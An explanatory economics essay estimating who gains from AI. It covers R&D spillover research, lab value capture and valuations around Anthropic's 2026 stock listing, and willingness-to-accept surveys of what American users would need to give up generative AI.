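Another approach is to measure how a company's research affects other companies. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated two effects that earlier work had mixed together. A company's research can help companies that work on similar technology, which learn from it, and hurt companies that sell similar products, which lose customers. Bloom and his co-authors used patents to measure how similar two companies' technology was, and sales by industry to measure how directly they competed. To check that research was causing the effects, they used changes in federal and state tax breaks that made research cheaper for some companies. They found that the return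 to society was at least twice the return to the company doing the research.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and found a wider gap. An extra dollar of research raised the output of all companies together by 57.7 cents a year, and the company that spent it gained 13.6 cents. By the paper's formula, only about 3.5 of those 13.6 cents came from the company becoming more productive. The other 10 came from taking business from rivals, which is a transfer between companies. So most of a company's profit from research can come at its competitors' expense, even when the research helps other companies far more than it helps the company itself.

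These returns of about 4 to 1 do not contradict Nordhaus's 50 to 1, because they measure something different. They are returns on one more dollar of research, not on all innovation. They also include the normal return on that dollar, and they count companies' output but not consumer surplus.

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates the return on research for the whole US economy rather than for individual companies. The United States spends about 2.7% of its GDP on research and development each year, and income per person grows about 1.8% a year. If the research causes this growth, each year's spending makes the country 1.8% richer permanently. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 1.8/5, or 36%, of a year's GDP. Dividing 36% by 2.7% gives a benefit of $13.30 for every dollar spent.

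This calculation includes the cost of failed projects, which studies of successful inventions leave out. It also credits research with all growth, so Jones and Summers tried several corrections. Including the investment in buildings and equipment that new ideas require cuts the benefit to between $4 and $5.30. Counting better health, or growth that official statistics miss, raises it. They consider $5 a conservative estimate and think $10 or even $20 is reasonable.

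Jones and Summers's result is an average over everything from vaccines to video games, and it does not show how makers and users divide the benefit. Applied to AI, it would imply at least $5 billion of benefit from a $1 billion training run that produced nothing useful. Jones and Summers list duplicated research as one reason companies can invest too much, and several frontier labs are paying separately to develop very similar models.

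### How much AI companies might keep

The share of AI's value that the labs eventually keep will depend on how much of the gain they can charge for at first and how quickly rivals catch up. Their current losses are weak evidence of what that share will be.

The earlier example of a service with a hundred potential buyers shows how much pricing power affects the company's share of the benefit. At $50 a month, which it could charge only if competition were weak, the company gets 64% of the combined surplus. If competition forces the price down to $10, its share falls to 10%, which is still well above 2%.

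The share of value a company captures also depends on how much buyers' values vary. Kremer (2015) uses this to explain why a drug that prevents a disease can earn its maker less than one that treats it. If all hundred buyers valued the service at $50, the company could charge just under $50 and keep almost all of the value. Because their values range from $0 to $100, a single price leaves a lot of surplus with the buyers who value the service most. Frontier labs can recover some of that surplus by offering several subscription tiers, charging by usage and negotiating with large customers individually.

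Nordhaus expected information companies to keep little of the value they create, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. His example was the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which had once taken many scholars and editors to imitate, but by 2004 people could read Microsoft's Encarta online for free. Cheap open-weight models put similar pressure on frontier labs' prices.

Closed models are harder to copy because labs keep them on their own servers and sell only the answers. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching models, which gives a rough idea of how much extra the closed labs could charge. Some of that money paid for research, so the figure isn't an estimate of the value the labs captured.

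Control of computing power could make the labs' advantage last longer. A rival that knows how to build a frontier model still needs enough chips to train it and serve it to millions of people. If only three or four companies can afford those chips, they may keep prices high for years. But the need for chips also lets chipmakers charge the labs more, so some of the value captured from AI's users would become the chipmakers' profit. Anyone who looked only at the labs' accounts would then underestimate how much value the whole industry captured.

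Suppose a lab keeps half of the gain from a new model in the first year. Under Nordhaus's assumptions about growth and discounting, the lab captures about 3% of the total benefit if its share decays at 100% a year, which leaves it with a little over a third of its starting share after one year. If its share decays at 5% a year, it captures 29%. Prices for older capabilities have fallen quickly, which suggests that imitation has been rapid so far. Investors in the labs are presumably hoping for slower imitation. Nordhaus suspected that investors in the dot-com boom had made the same bet and overestimated what new companies could keep.

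### Whether users gain more than makers

Together, these studies are good evidence that other people usually gain more from an innovation than its maker does, because they use very different methods and data and have different flaws. It would be surprising if AI were an exception, especially while several labs compete and free versions are widely available. Even a lab that captured 29% of the benefit would leave more than twice as much for everyone else.

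The support for any particular ratio is much weaker. For AI, the ratio could plausibly fall anywhere between about 2 to 1 and more than 50 to 1, depending mostly on how competition develops. Even with the right ratio, calculating the total requires knowing one of its two parts. If a lab keeps 2% of the value it creates, the other 98% could be worth $1 billion or $1 trillion.

Revenue is also a worse guide to benefit when companies keep only a small share of the value they create. If every AI company reliably kept half, its profit would roughly indicate how much its users benefited. When companies keep only a few per cent, a small change in competition can double their profit or wipe it out with hardly any effect on users.

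Philipson and Jena's low figure made them worry that drug companies that keep only 5% of the benefit will do too little research, and they recommended letting makers of new technologies keep more. The same reasoning would support public funding for AI research that does a lot of good but earns little. It is a weaker argument for speeding up research that investors are already eager to fund, and it applies only where the benefits to other people outweigh the harm.

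## What a company's valuation measures

A company's valuation is a price for its future profits, so it depends on how much of AI's value investors expect the company to keep. It doesn't include the value that customers and everyone else gain.

### Discounting future profits

A promise of $100 in a year is worth less than $100 now, because money can earn a return in the meantime. An investor who could earn 10% on something equally risky would pay at most $100/1.10, or about $91, for the promise. That 10% is the discount rate, and it goes up when interest rates rise or a company's profits look riskier.

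If investors expect the owners to receive a profit of π₁ next year, π₂ the year after and so on, and the discount rate is *r*, the company is worth

*V* = π₁/(1 + *r*) + π₂/(1 + *r*)² + π₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Profit here means the cash left for the owners after wages, taxes, investment and every other cost. If it stays the same forever, the sum is π₁/*r*. If it grows at a steady rate *g* below *r*, the sum is π₁/(*r* − *g*).

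Suppose a bakery earns its owner $20,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $200,000. If interest rates fall and the discount rate drops to 8%, it is worth $250,000, although it sells the same bread to the same people. If the rate stays at 10% but buyers start to expect profits to grow by 5% a year, it is worth $400,000, even though it has not yet sold any more bread.

Now suppose an equally good bakery is about to open next door, charge the same prices and take half the customers. The first bakery's value falls from $200,000 to $100,000. The town will eat the same amount of bread, and the new bakery is worth the other $100,000.

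### How profit and benefit come apart

Market power can raise a valuation while making society worse off. In the earlier example of an AI service with a hundred possible buyers, a company that charges $10 a month earns $450 a month, or $5,400 a year. With a discount rate of 10% and no fixed costs, it is worth $54,000. If its only rival closes and the company raises its price to $50 a month, its yearly profit rises to $27,000 and its valuation rises fivefold to $270,000. But the combined surplus of the company and its customers falls from $4,500 a month to $3,500.

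Competition has the opposite effect. If a new rival forced the price back down to $10, the valuation would fall by 80% and the customers' surplus would more than triple.

Technical progress can also help users at investors' expense. Customers spend less when their software reuses earlier results or sends easy requests to cheaper models, as Peterson notes in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). On the cloud platform Vercel, customers used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July 2026 as in June, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%.

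Investors also pay more for a lab if they expect its models to replace workers. If the lab can charge an employer $30,000 a year for an AI agent that does the job of a clerk who earns $50,000, its valuation rises by the same amount whether the clerk finds a better job or never works again.

Weaker regulation can have a similar effect. Suppose a safety rule costs a lab $1 billion a year and prevents $3 billion a year of harm to other people. At a discount rate of 10%, repealing the rule would add $10 billion to the lab's valuation and leave society $2 billion a year worse off. If the rule prevented no harm, repealing it would be a good idea, and the valuation would rise by the same $10 billion.

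### Shares as insurance

Some people may buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a household that could lose out from a sudden leap in AI. In the main example, the leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends grow faster than the rest of the economy during the leap, so their shares work like insurance and the household will pay extra for them. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

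Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper to his specification. Its numbers come from assumed values, so they don't show how much of today's share prices this motive explains. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means AI shares can rise in value as people become more worried about what AI will do to them. In the model, a government programme to compensate the losers would lower AI share prices, because households would have less need to hold them as insurance.

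The model also includes a chance that the leap kills everyone. If one in five leaps did, the yearly risk of human extinction would be 0.2%, and AI shares would still cost 20.5 times their dividends. The risk of extinction lowers the price only because the shares would pay nothing afterwards, so an equally likely disaster that bankrupted the AI companies but left everyone alive would lower it just as much.

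### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Investors had expected Anthropic to be worth about $2 trillion when it listed, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). On November 18, 2026, it priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. That price was still above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026).

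The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and soon fell back. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the shares closed below $83 as late as November 25 and at $121.04 on December 3. That is a rise of more than 45% in eight days.

Published figures for the whole company hide most of this rise because they use different share counts, a problem that comparing share prices avoids. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when a share cost $82.78. MarketWatch put it at $1.58 trillion, only 5% more, when a share cost $121.04. Dina's figure uses a larger, "fully diluted" count, meaning it includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. On that count, Anthropic would be worth about $2.2 trillion at $121.04 a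 share.

Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) links the fall in Anthropic's share price to a wider sell-off in technology shares, rising interest rates and worries about the cost of computing. Higher interest rates can lower a valuation by raising the discount rate, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. Peter Andersen, a fund manager quoted in the article, thought the shares, like those in most listings, had "probably" been "overpriced" to begin with.

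Part of the recovery may have come from index funds, which buy every share in an index without judging whether it is worth the price. MSCI, which compiles such indexes, was due to add Anthropic at the close of trading on November 30. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that by the end of the year index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. Anthropic (2026) put the offering at 1.127 billion shares, only about 6% of the fully diluted total, so purchases on this scale could well move the price. Nasdaq announced late on December 3 that Anthropic would also join the Nasdaq-100 index, which was too late to have caused the rise, though investors may have expected it.

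Other explanations had more to do with the company's products. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) quotes Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, who recommended the shares partly because businesses were quickly adopting Anthropic's new models. At least a dozen analysts rated the shares a buy, and none recommended selling.

By November 30, Anthropic's shares had gained 36% in five days amid rumours of a breakthrough, according to *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026). The research Anthropic published that day only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards, and the company saw no risk to today's security, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that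 the two companies had separately found other weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not consider these an immediate threat, but they supported the US government's call for a faster move to newer standards.

Finding weaknesses in encryption early gives defenders time to act. It is also a sign of abilities that criminals would like to have, and everyone who relies on the old encryption will have to pay to replace it. Investors could reasonably bid up the lab's shares whether the discovery did more good or more harm, because a lab whose models can do such difficult work will probably find plenty of customers.

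The shares first closed above $100 on November 30, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing a framework for AI regulation. He also announced that the company had delayed training its next model until January. There was so much news that day that we can't tell from the price what investors thought of his proposals, so the rise isn't clear evidence against the idea that weaker regulation raises valuations. Investors may have thought that new rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more, or they may have been reacting to the news about encryption and index funds.

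Anthropic's valuation rose by over 45% between November 25 and December 3, though its customers were using much the same Claude on both dates. If valuation measured benefit, Anthropic's benefit would have grown by the same percentage in those eight days. The valuation could rise that quickly because it depends on expectations of decades of profit, which investors can sensibly change in a week.

### What the price requires

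At $82.78 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly 40 times its sales over the previous year, so nearly all of its valuation depended on expectations about its future. Peterson calculates how much revenue would justify the valuations from earlier private funding rounds, which were $965 billion for Anthropic in May 2026 and $852 billion for OpenAI in March.

His main calculation for Anthropic starts from annualised revenue of $47 billion and uses a discount rate of 15%. It assumes that the cash left over for investors rises from −10% to 25% of revenue over ten years, and that revenue then grows by 2% a year forever. On these assumptions, Anthropic's revenue would need to grow by 41% a year for ten years, to about $1.47 trillion a year. About three quarters of the valuation comes from cash that investors would receive after the tenth year.

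The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 10%, the revenue required in year ten drops to $638 billion. If two investors both expect Anthropic to reach that revenue, the one who accepts a 10% return would value the company at $965 billion, while the one who wants 15% would value it at about $430 billion by Peterson's formula.

If investors accept a 10% return and the company eventually keeps 40% of its revenue instead of 25%, revenue of $386 billion is enough to justify the valuation. The wider margin would be good for society if it came from cheaper computing, but not if it came from weak competition, and either might be the cause.

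At the $1.5 trillion valuation implied by the listing, the same formula requires yearly revenue of about $2.3 trillion under Peterson's main assumptions, or $610 billion under his most favourable ones. Customers who freely paid even $610 billion a year would presumably get at least that much value from what they bought, so a high valuation suggests that investors expect AI to be very useful to its customers. But it is a poor guide to how useful, because the same valuation is consistent with revenue forecasts that differ almost fourfold.

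*Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) makes a related criticism of analysts who summarise a company's AI plans in a single growth rate. That rate combines many separate bets, such as whether a project will succeed and whether managers will expand or abandon it. Nobody can recover the individual bets from the valuation.

Buyers may also have their own reasons to pay a high price. Peterson points out that some investors sell computing power to the labs they invest in, so they can gain from those sales as well as from their shares. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of stock at $83 a share to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

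### The alchemist fallacy

Once other people copy an alchemist who has learned to turn lead into gold, gold will become nearly as cheap as lead. Everyone who wants gold will be able to afford it, and the alchemist will earn very little. He would therefore overestimate his fortune if he calculated it at today's gold price. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blamed this kind of mistake for the 1990s bubble in technology shares.

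The NBER summary of Nordhaus's earlier paper gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that computers, software, telecommunications and similar industries made up 5% of the American economy, and that after 1995 their productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year at no cost. They would then add about $75 billion of social surplus in the early years. If the companies could keep 90% of the surplus, their total value would rise by $6 trillion, which is close to what happened to their share prices between 1995 and 2000. With Nordhaus's estimates of what innovators keep (about 2.2% over an innovation's life), it would rise by only $400 billion.

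Society gains the same amount from the technology in both calculations. The valuations differ by a factor of 15 because of who gets the money.

This does not prove that investors expected companies to keep 90%. They might have hoped for even faster growth or been willing to accept a lower return, and either could have produced the same prices. Nordhaus offered his explanation as speculation in 2004 and stated it more firmly a year later. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the general problem, citing the economist Eugene Fama. Any test of whether the market has priced a share correctly also tests the analyst's own model, so an AI share that looks too expensive may mean that the model has left something out.

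If investors in AI are wrong to expect high prices to last once AI is abundant, they will lose money while users do well. A crash in AI shares could therefore mean that fierce competition had made AI very cheap. People still found the internet useful after the dot-com crash. But a crash could also mean that AI had disappointed everyone, and share prices would look much the same in either case.

### What investors know

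The best defence of valuations is that they pool information from many people. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge that no single person or planner has. A hospital manager knows whether her staff use the AI system she bought, and a chip engineer knows how quickly computing costs are falling. Neither could forecast the AI market alone, but both can buy or sell shares, and so can thousands of others who each know something different. Unlike most commentators on AI, they also lose money when they are wrong.

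A valuation of $1.5 trillion is evidence that demand for AI will be large and will last, and a policymaker who thinks AI is a passing fad should find it troubling. The valuation also helps show how easily a lab can pay for its plans, since a higher share price lets it raise more money by selling the same number of shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering, before fees. When a government announces a new rule on a day with little other news, the change in a lab's share price can give a rough idea of what investors expect the rule to cost the company.

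Investors have a reason to trade on information only if it affects profits. Suppose a trader discovers that free chatbots help millions of people catch diseases early. She cannot make money from this unless the labs find a way to charge for it or it brings in paying customers. If she discovers that chatbots make their heaviest users miserable, she has no reason to sell her shares unless she expects those users to leave or sue, or governments to intervene.

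## Estimates of what users gain from generative AI

One way to measure how much people benefit from AI is to offer them money to stop using it. If someone turns down $50 to go without chatbots for a month, a month of access must be worth more than $50 to them. Willingness to accept (WTA) is economists' term for the smallest payment a person would take to give up something they have.

The best-known estimates of what Americans gain from AI use this method. They suggest that users gain far more than they pay, but the totals depend heavily on a small group who turned down large hypothetical payments.

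### The Stanford surveys

For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed American adults in July 2025 and March 2026. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the samples to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. The survey ended early for anyone who had never used generative AI. After removing unreliable responses, they had 1,491 people in the first survey and 1,908 in the second.

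The main question was whether the person would give up AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. The survey software picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Each person saw only one offer and answered yes or no.

A single answer says little about the person who gives it, since someone who refuses $20 might hold out for $21 or for $2,000. But because the offers are random, the people who see $20 are much like the people who see $200, and comparing the groups shows how many users hold out at each price. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives the results of an earlier survey, from late 2024, which used slightly different offers:

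| Offer for a month without AI | Users who refused | Added to the average WTA since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

A user whose WTA is $60 would refuse every offer from $1 to $59, so adding up the share of users who refuse at each dollar gives the average WTA. If you plot these shares against the offers, assume that everyone would refuse $0 and join the points with straight lines, the area underneath is about $98 a month. The last column of the table shows how much of that area lies between each offer and the one before it. Collis multiplied $98 by 82.3 million regular users and 12 months to get $97 billion, his estimate of what Americans gained from generative AI in 2024. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a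 post on an economics blog, puts this at about 0.33% of US GDP, less than the blogger expected.

For the later surveys, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the answers. If *m* is the median WTA and *p* is the offer, the share of users who refuse is

1 / (1 + (*p*/*m*)^β).

Half of users refuse an offer equal to the median, and β sets how quickly the share who refuse falls as the offer rises. The average is the area under this curve between $0 and $500. The average rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the median rose from about $3.40 to $11.40.

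To get the number of users, they took the US population aged 18 to 64 and multiplied it by the share of adults who used generative AI in another survey, which was 56% in late 2025. The total is then

$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year.

The same calculation for 2025 gives $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from the higher value per user, $20 billion from the larger number of users, and $5 billion from both rising at once. All of these totals are too low because they leave out everyone aged 65 and over.

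Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, an online tracker by the same group, raised the estimate to $183 billion in July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly. That fall could be noise, since fewer than 300 people answered at each price. It could also be because new users value AI less than existing users do, even if no one's own valuation fell. If a hundred users would accept an average of $125 to give up AI, and ten new users would accept $20, the average drops to about $115.

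### How much depends on a few users

In March 2026, the average payment users would accept to give up chatbots for a month was about eleven times the median. Half of users would have accepted the price of a sandwich, while 12% refused $500.

In the late-2024 results, about $50 of the $98 average comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, where only a minority of users still refused the money. The survey made no offers between those two amounts, so about half of the $97 billion depends on the answers at those amounts and a straight line drawn between them.

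The $500 cap in the later surveys biases the average downwards, because someone who would need $2,000 counts as if $500 were enough. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as conservative. But the cap also greatly affects the result. The median and average they report imply that β is about 0.41, so raising the offer from $250 to $500 persuades only about a fifth of the people who were still refusing. If this pattern continued without limit, the average would be infinite. The same curve would give a total of about $280 billion a year with a cap of $1,000, and about $90 billion with a cap of $200.

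The curve may also be slightly too high at the top. It implies that 17% or 18% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did.

Many of the refusals are believable. A freelance programmer who does most of her work with Claude could easily lose more than $500 by going without it for a month. But some people refuse every offer in a survey because they dislike the question, don't believe they would be paid, or click without much thought. If three of the twelve percentage points were refusals of this kind, from people who would have accepted very little, the yearly total would be about $21 billion too high.

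*What AI is actually worth*, a post on a personal blog, points out that using the median instead of the average would cut the total from $172 billion to $16 billion. This is a useful check on how much the total depends on people with high values, but the lower figure isn't an estimate of consumer surplus, which is the sum of what every user gains. Suppose three people would need $2, $10 and $300 to give up AI. Together they gain $312 from having it. Multiplying the median by three gives $30, and would still give $30 if the third person needed $3,000. The median describes the typical user, who in 2026 did not seem to gain very much.

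High values were most common among people who used AI often. With other characteristics held constant, regular users had a median willingness to accept (WTA) about $37 a month higher than infrequent users. Using AI at work added about $9, and having a paid subscription added only about $3. Income made little difference, which reduces the concern that a dollar total mostly reflects the preferences of rich people.

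### Hypothetical and real offers

Nobody in the Stanford surveys received money or had to give up anything. People often answer hypothetical questions differently from questions with real stakes, and the error can go in either direction. *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Lee, 2023) asked people whether they would donate $5 to children with cancer. When the question was hypothetical, 61.3% said yes, but only 29.7% did when the $5 was real.

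People seem to ask for too little when an offer to give up an online service is hypothetical. In another of Lee's experiments, the median price for a week without Facebook was $4.94 when the offer was hypothetical and $15.61 when some participants would really have to give it up. Some of the difference arose because those participants also had to let the researchers monitor them. When Lee encouraged careful answers to the hypothetical question, the median was $11.58, and it rose to $15.00 when he also asked people to imagine being monitored. So people apparently wanted about $3.50 for the monitoring.

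The Stanford figures are too low if people underestimate how much they would miss chatbots, as they do with Facebook. But there is no good reason to expect the same error, because habitually scrolling through Facebook is quite different from asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

Researchers have offered people real money to give up AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) is an experiment that paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. A browser extension blocked the websites and checked that users stayed away. The experiment started with 7,900 American users, of whom 2,895 were willing to stop for $40 a week and met the other conditions, such as using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and having Chrome as their main browser.

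At least 37% of the users screened would therefore accept about $170 a month. The true share must be higher, because some of the others would have taken the money but were excluded for using the wrong browser or using ChatGPT too little. The Stanford curve implies that about 75% of users would accept $170, which is consistent with a minimum of 37%, but so low a minimum is a weak test of the curve. A better test would offer different people different amounts, as the Stanford surveys did, and then hold them to their answers.

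Online samples may also bias these estimates. People on Prolific spend more time online than most and may use AI more, which would push the average up. They are also used to doing small tasks for a few dollars, so they might accept lower offers than other people would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that such biases probably affect every survey in a similar way, which would make the estimated growth from 2025 to 2026 more reliable than the estimate for either year.

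### Giving something up and paying for it

Economists usually measure consumer surplus as willingness to pay (WTP) minus the price. Another measure, willingness to accept (WTA), is the payment that would make up for losing the product. Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains that WTA doesn't require subtracting the price. Someone who gets $60 of value from a $20 subscription would save $20 by giving it up, so a payment of $40, equal to her consumer surplus, would compensate her. This method works less well when her employer pays for the subscription or she has already paid for the year.

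WTA is usually larger than WTP, partly because people can pay only what they can afford but can ask for any amount, and partly because they tend to dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. *What AI is actually worth* cites a review by the economists John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, who found that WTA was about seven times WTP on average. Dividing $124.50 by seven gives about $18 a month, or $24 billion a year.

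That correction is probably too large. Horowitz and McConnell's average covers many kinds of goods, including public goods that people don't normally buy, and they found smaller gaps for ordinary goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose WTA because their respondents already had access to chatbots, which makes sense for measuring how much people would lose without them. WTP is the more natural measure for a model that nobody has yet.

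Researchers can also measure WTP with real money at stake. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people tried four chatbots and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then picked one of the four at random. Anyone whose bid was at least the cost of providing that subscription got it and paid that cost, and anyone who bid less got nothing. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, people do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. Someone who values it at £5 but bids £2 will miss a bargain if it costs £3, and if she bids £8 she might have to pay £7.

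The blog post also notes that only about 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it in early 2026, although the cheapest plan it considers cost $20 and the average American user supposedly needed $124.50 to give AI up. These figures conflict less than they seem to. People who don't pay still get the free version, so not paying shows only that the extra features aren't worth $20 to them. More than half of the Stanford respondents also valued AI at less than $20 a month. And the 6% covers ChatGPT users worldwide, while a quarter of the American respondents had a paid subscription to some AI tool.

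The post would halve the estimate again for substitutes such as search engines, Wikipedia and colleagues, but a careful respondent has already taken these into account, because someone who gave up chatbots for a month would still have them. The estimate would be far too high for one company's product, because someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini. Some respondents may have thought the question was about losing just one product, because the printed questionnaire asks about giving up "any AI tool".

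After further discounts for work use and for the influence of enthusiasts, the post estimates the gain at about $25 billion a year, with a range of $5 billion to $60 billion. Oddly, this is slightly more than the $24 billion that remained after the first correction alone. The discounts are one blogger's judgement, and some of them overlap. Still, reasonable people could defend numbers well below $172 billion, as the post says.

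### The comparison with revenue

Collis and Brynjolfsson first published their $97 billion estimate in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025. *The consumer surplus from AI*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes their comparison of it with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States in 2024. In his slides, Collis concludes that consumers received about 93% of the gains ($97 billion of $104 billion). This counts all of the companies' revenue as their gain, although they spent most or all of it running their models and developing new ones.

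In the 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate with $14.2 billion, which they describe as the main AI companies' worldwide revenue from consumers. The ratio is about 12 to 1. They treat the $14.2 billion as an upper limit on revenue from American consumers because it includes other countries.

The number is the research firm Gartner's (2025) forecast of "end-user spending" on generative AI models for that year. In its announcement, Gartner discusses spending by organisations and never calls the figure consumer revenue. Gartner (2026) later put the 2025 figure at $13 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. Comparing the 2026 surplus with 2026 spending would halve the ratio to about 6 to 1.

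Even that forecast looks low. OpenAI and Anthropic together had $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so Gartner must have left out much of what the labs sell or badly underestimated their growth.

A bigger problem is that the surplus and the revenue it is compared with cover different uses of AI. Almost half of the respondents in March 2026 used AI for work. If an accountant refuses $200 to give up Claude because her job would be miserable without it, the surplus includes the value she gets from it at work. But if her employer pays for Claude, the payment is business revenue, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues mean to leave out.

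*What AI is actually worth* instead compares the surplus with all AI revenue in the United States, which it estimates at $80 billion to $100 billion a year in early 2026. This lowers the ratio to about 2 to 1. The comparison has the opposite problem, since it counts everything businesses pay for AI but not what they and their customers gain from it.

It makes more sense to compare users' gains with the labs' losses. WTA is net of what users pay, so the combined gain to users and labs is the surplus plus the labs' profits, or minus their losses. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined operating losses of about $11.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $46 billion annualized. If the Stanford total of $183 billion is right, American users alone gain about four times the annualized losses. If the blogger's $25 billion is closer, they gain about half as much as the labs lose, and the argument that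 AI's benefits already exceed those losses would depend on users in other countries, businesses and the value of research for future models.

### Time saved at home

Besides asking people what AI is worth to them, researchers can look at how their behaviour changes when they start using it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used records of everything more than 200,000 American households did online on their home computers between 2021 and 2024. They sorted websites into leisure (such as games and social media) and productive activities (such as education, shopping and job hunting).

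People who start using ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, or may have just lost a job or gone back to college, so something else could explain a change in their browsing. Blank and colleagues therefore looked at which websites each household had used in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Spending a lot of time on sites whose work a chatbot can do made a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. The researchers then checked whether the browsing of these households changed more than that of similar households.

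Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the share of browsing time that households spent on leisure by about 30 percentage points. Time on productive activities did not change, even counting time spent on ChatGPT. Total browsing time rose, and households would normally spend some of the extra time on productive tasks. Because these households did not, Blank and colleagues infer that the households finished those tasks faster. In their model, ChatGPT made productive browsing between 76% and 176% more efficient, so a task that used to take an hour would take between 22 and 34 minutes.

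These effects are enormous, but the estimates rest on a small difference between households. A household whose browsing in 2021 was one standard deviation more suited to ChatGPT was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used it by the end of 2024. An effect of 30 points on each adopter corresponds to a difference of about 0.75 points between households one standard deviation apart. If something else, such as the end of pandemic-era schooling at home, had widened the gap in their leisure time by half a point, the estimate would be off by 20 points. The data also leave out phones, so a household that moved its shopping and job applications to a phone would seem to spend a larger share of its time on leisure.

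In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert accepts that the model's assumptions are debatable but writes that nearly all reasonable choices imply large gains. The study puts no dollar value on these gains. For someone who values an hour of free time at $15, AI would have to save a little over eight hours a month to be worth the Stanford average of $124.50, and about 45 minutes to be worth the median. Both seem possible for different people, which would be consistent with a large gap between the average and the median.

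In his 2023 paper, Lee also estimated the value of older and less visible kinds of AI. He asked people to choose the best and worst of several options, such as losing a service or earning $10 less. From their answers, he estimated what they would pay for 12 services that use AI, including fraud alerts from credit card companies. The total was $189.1 billion a year in the United States. It is close to the Stanford figures by coincidence, because Lee studied different services and used a different method.

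### Other countries

Most people who use chatbots live outside the United States, and there is much less evidence about what they gain. Two studies look at students. Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, asked 420 university students in Bogotá to choose between using generative AI for one, two or four weeks and receiving various sums of money, some of them delayed. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, registered an experiment in which 2,310 students in six European countries choose between subscriptions that differ in price, accuracy, privacy and limits on use. Students are unusually keen users, so neither study can be used to estimate the total gain for a whole country.

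The worldwide gain is almost certainly far below the roughly $1.8 trillion a year that comes from applying the American average of $124.50 a month to all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Collis reports that, across ten other digital goods, people's valuations are about 0.68% higher in countries where income per person is 1% higher. If chatbots followed the same pattern, users in a country with a tenth of American income would value them at about a fifth as much, or $26 a month. That would still be a larger share of their income than $124.50 is of an American's.

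### What the surveys leave out

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that their total captures AI's full effect on society. It excludes the profits and losses of AI companies and all effects on people other than the user. One such effect they mention is a change in the speed of scientific discovery, which could easily be worth more than everything the surveys measure. Respondents may also have forgotten the AI in search engines and customer service, which many people use without thinking of it as AI.

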